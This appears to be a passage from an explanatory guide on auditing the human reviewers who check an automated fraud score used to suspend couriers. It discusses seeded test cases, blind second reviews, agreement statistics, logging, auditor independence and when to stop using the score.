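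Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the screeners found visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario in 34%. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic. On the platform, a seeded courier with no order history would be just as easy to spot. The auditor can check whether reviewers recognise the tests by showing them a mix of real and seeded past cases and asking which were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, their results on the seeded cases are weak evidence of how they handle ordinary ones.

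The audit toolkit in the ICO's *Human review* suggests a harsher variant it calls mystery shopping, which involves giving reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This could show whether a reviewer sticks to a sound judgement under pressure. It could also teach reviewers to distrust their own case files, so an auditor should use it rarely and explain it afterwards.

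### Blind second reviews

Since seeded cases are artificial, the auditor should also have a second reviewer decide some real cases again. The second reviewer gets the incident record but not the score, the first decision or the first reviewer's reasons. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and calls for samples that include different outcomes. For the platform, 10% is 239 cases, which would take another 60 hours to review. A random sample of that size would contain only about 56 confirmed suspensions, so the auditor should draw half the sample from confirmed suspensions.

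The agreement rate overstates how consistent reviewers are, because some agreement happens by chance. On the platform's usual mix of flags, two careful reviewers whose errors are independent would agree on 82% of cases. Two reviewers who each overrode 76.6% of flags at random would agree on 64%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.82 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.5.

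Even a perfect agreement rate can be misleading, because two reviewers always agree if they both confirm every score or both trust the same outdated map. Reviewers who sit side by side can also discuss cases and settle on the same answers. The auditor can learn more from the disagreements than from the rate. For each disagreement, someone should find the fact that decides the case, such as whether the bridge was closed, and tell both reviewers.

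### With and without the score

The last comparison is between decisions made with and without the score, and it tests how much the score influences them. The EDPS recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the system's support. If the platform withholds the score in one case in 20, as it might anyway to preserve reviewers' skills, it gets about 120 cases a month for this test. The software has to choose the cases at random, because reviewers choosing for themselves would hide the score in the easy ones.

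Suppose reviewers confirm 35% of suspensions when they see the score and 23% when they don't. After one month, the margin of error for the difference is about eight points, so the 12-point gap is probably real, and seeing the score is making reviewers harsher. The extra suspensions might still be correct, and the auditor needs seeded cases to find out.

If there is no difference, reviewers may be thinking for themselves, or they may know that every flagged courier scored above 80. A sharper test gives different reviewers copies of the same seeded file, one with a score of 81 and the other with 97. If the test uses enough files and assigns the copies at random, a higher rate of confirmation at 97 can only come from the score. The reasons those reviewers give would not hold up without it. The auditor must never try this on a real courier, because a false score could cost the courier a week's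 pay.

### What regulators and researchers have tested

Regulators have published more instructions for these tests than results from them. The EDPS's checklist covers error-detection rates, injected anomalies and outside audits, but it is a self-assessment tool and expressly not a test of compliance. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document their sample sizes, target accuracy and tolerances. Neither document includes results on how reviewers performed.

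The ICO's recruitment work in 2025 and 2026 was based on what employers chose to show it. The ICO found that employers could not consistently demonstrate how they kept hiring managers from relying too heavily on scores when they had many applications, so its finding is mainly about missing evidence. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner went further in 2025 by examining the supermarkets' own records, and found more misidentifications than the company had reported. That audit covered real decisions but did not use seeded cases.

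Of the research studies, a 2025 experiment by the Joint Research Centre comes closest to the comparison an auditor needs. It found that professionals followed fair and biased advice equally often. A Polish colonoscopy study from the same year measured doctors working without their software and found that their performance had declined. Neither study inserted test cases into people's ordinary workload, where a tired reviewer with a full queue would behave differently.

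### The log and the auditor

For every case, including seeded ones, the log should contain:

- the version of the software, the score and the threshold;
- who reviewed the case, when they opened and closed it, and which records they read;
- the provisional view, and the time when the score appeared;
- the decision and the reasons;
- any later appeal, correction or reversal by a manager.

The ICO asks for a log of overrides with reasons, but the auditor also needs the reasons for confirmed suspensions. The log also records a lot about the reviewers, and if their manager can use it to set bonuses, they will decide cases to make their own records look good. The manager should therefore see only team results, except when a reviewer needs training.

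The fraud team should not run the audit, because it comes closer to meeting its targets when reviewers confirm more suspensions. The reviewers' manager should not run it either, because the manager would be assessing their own work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which repairs the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. On the platform, the reviewers handle real-time oversight and the software team handles systemic oversight. A compliance officer who reports directly to the board could handle compliance oversight and run the audit. An outside auditor is more independent, but the platform pays the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. Letting the couriers' representatives help choose the auditor and read the results would reduce that risk.

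Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat such tests. Obvious times to repeat them are when there is new software, a new threshold or a largely new team. A platform that suspends people every day should probably repeat them at least once a year.

### When to stop using the score

The platform has to set its limits for the test results before seeing them, because almost any figure can be made to look acceptable afterwards. It should stop using the score for suspensions at once if reviewers can't lift a suspension, or if they confirm wrong flags about as often as right ones, because in either case the score alone determines who is suspended.

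The platform might tolerate reviewers confirming 10% of the wrong flags seeded as tests. If they confirm 50 out of 200, the error rate is 25%, give or take six points, which is clearly too high, and the suspensions should stop. If they confirm 26, the rate is 13%, give or take nearly five points, so the true rate could be above or below 10%. The platform should then run more cases and meanwhile have a second reviewer check every confirmed suspension, since couriers shouldn't be wrongly suspended while the platform gathers a larger sample.

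Under the EDPS's stricter checklist, a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm is deficient and should not be put into use until the risks have been dealt with. Read literally, this would rule out the courier score, because people have to correct five out of six flags. That is the right answer if the software suspends couriers before a person reviews the flag. If it only selects files for a person to read while the courier keeps working, a wrong flag takes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, and the score may still be worth having.

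When a bad result comes from one person, the platform can review decisions again without switching anything off, as the ICO's toolkit provides for after "one rogue human reviewer". If the whole team fails, the toolkit suggests working manually for an agreed period while developers make repairs. During that period, the platform could take cases from customer complaints and random checks, and hold back disputed pay. It should also have new reviewers re-examine every suspension the team has confirmed since it last passed the test, starting with the couriers who are still locked out.
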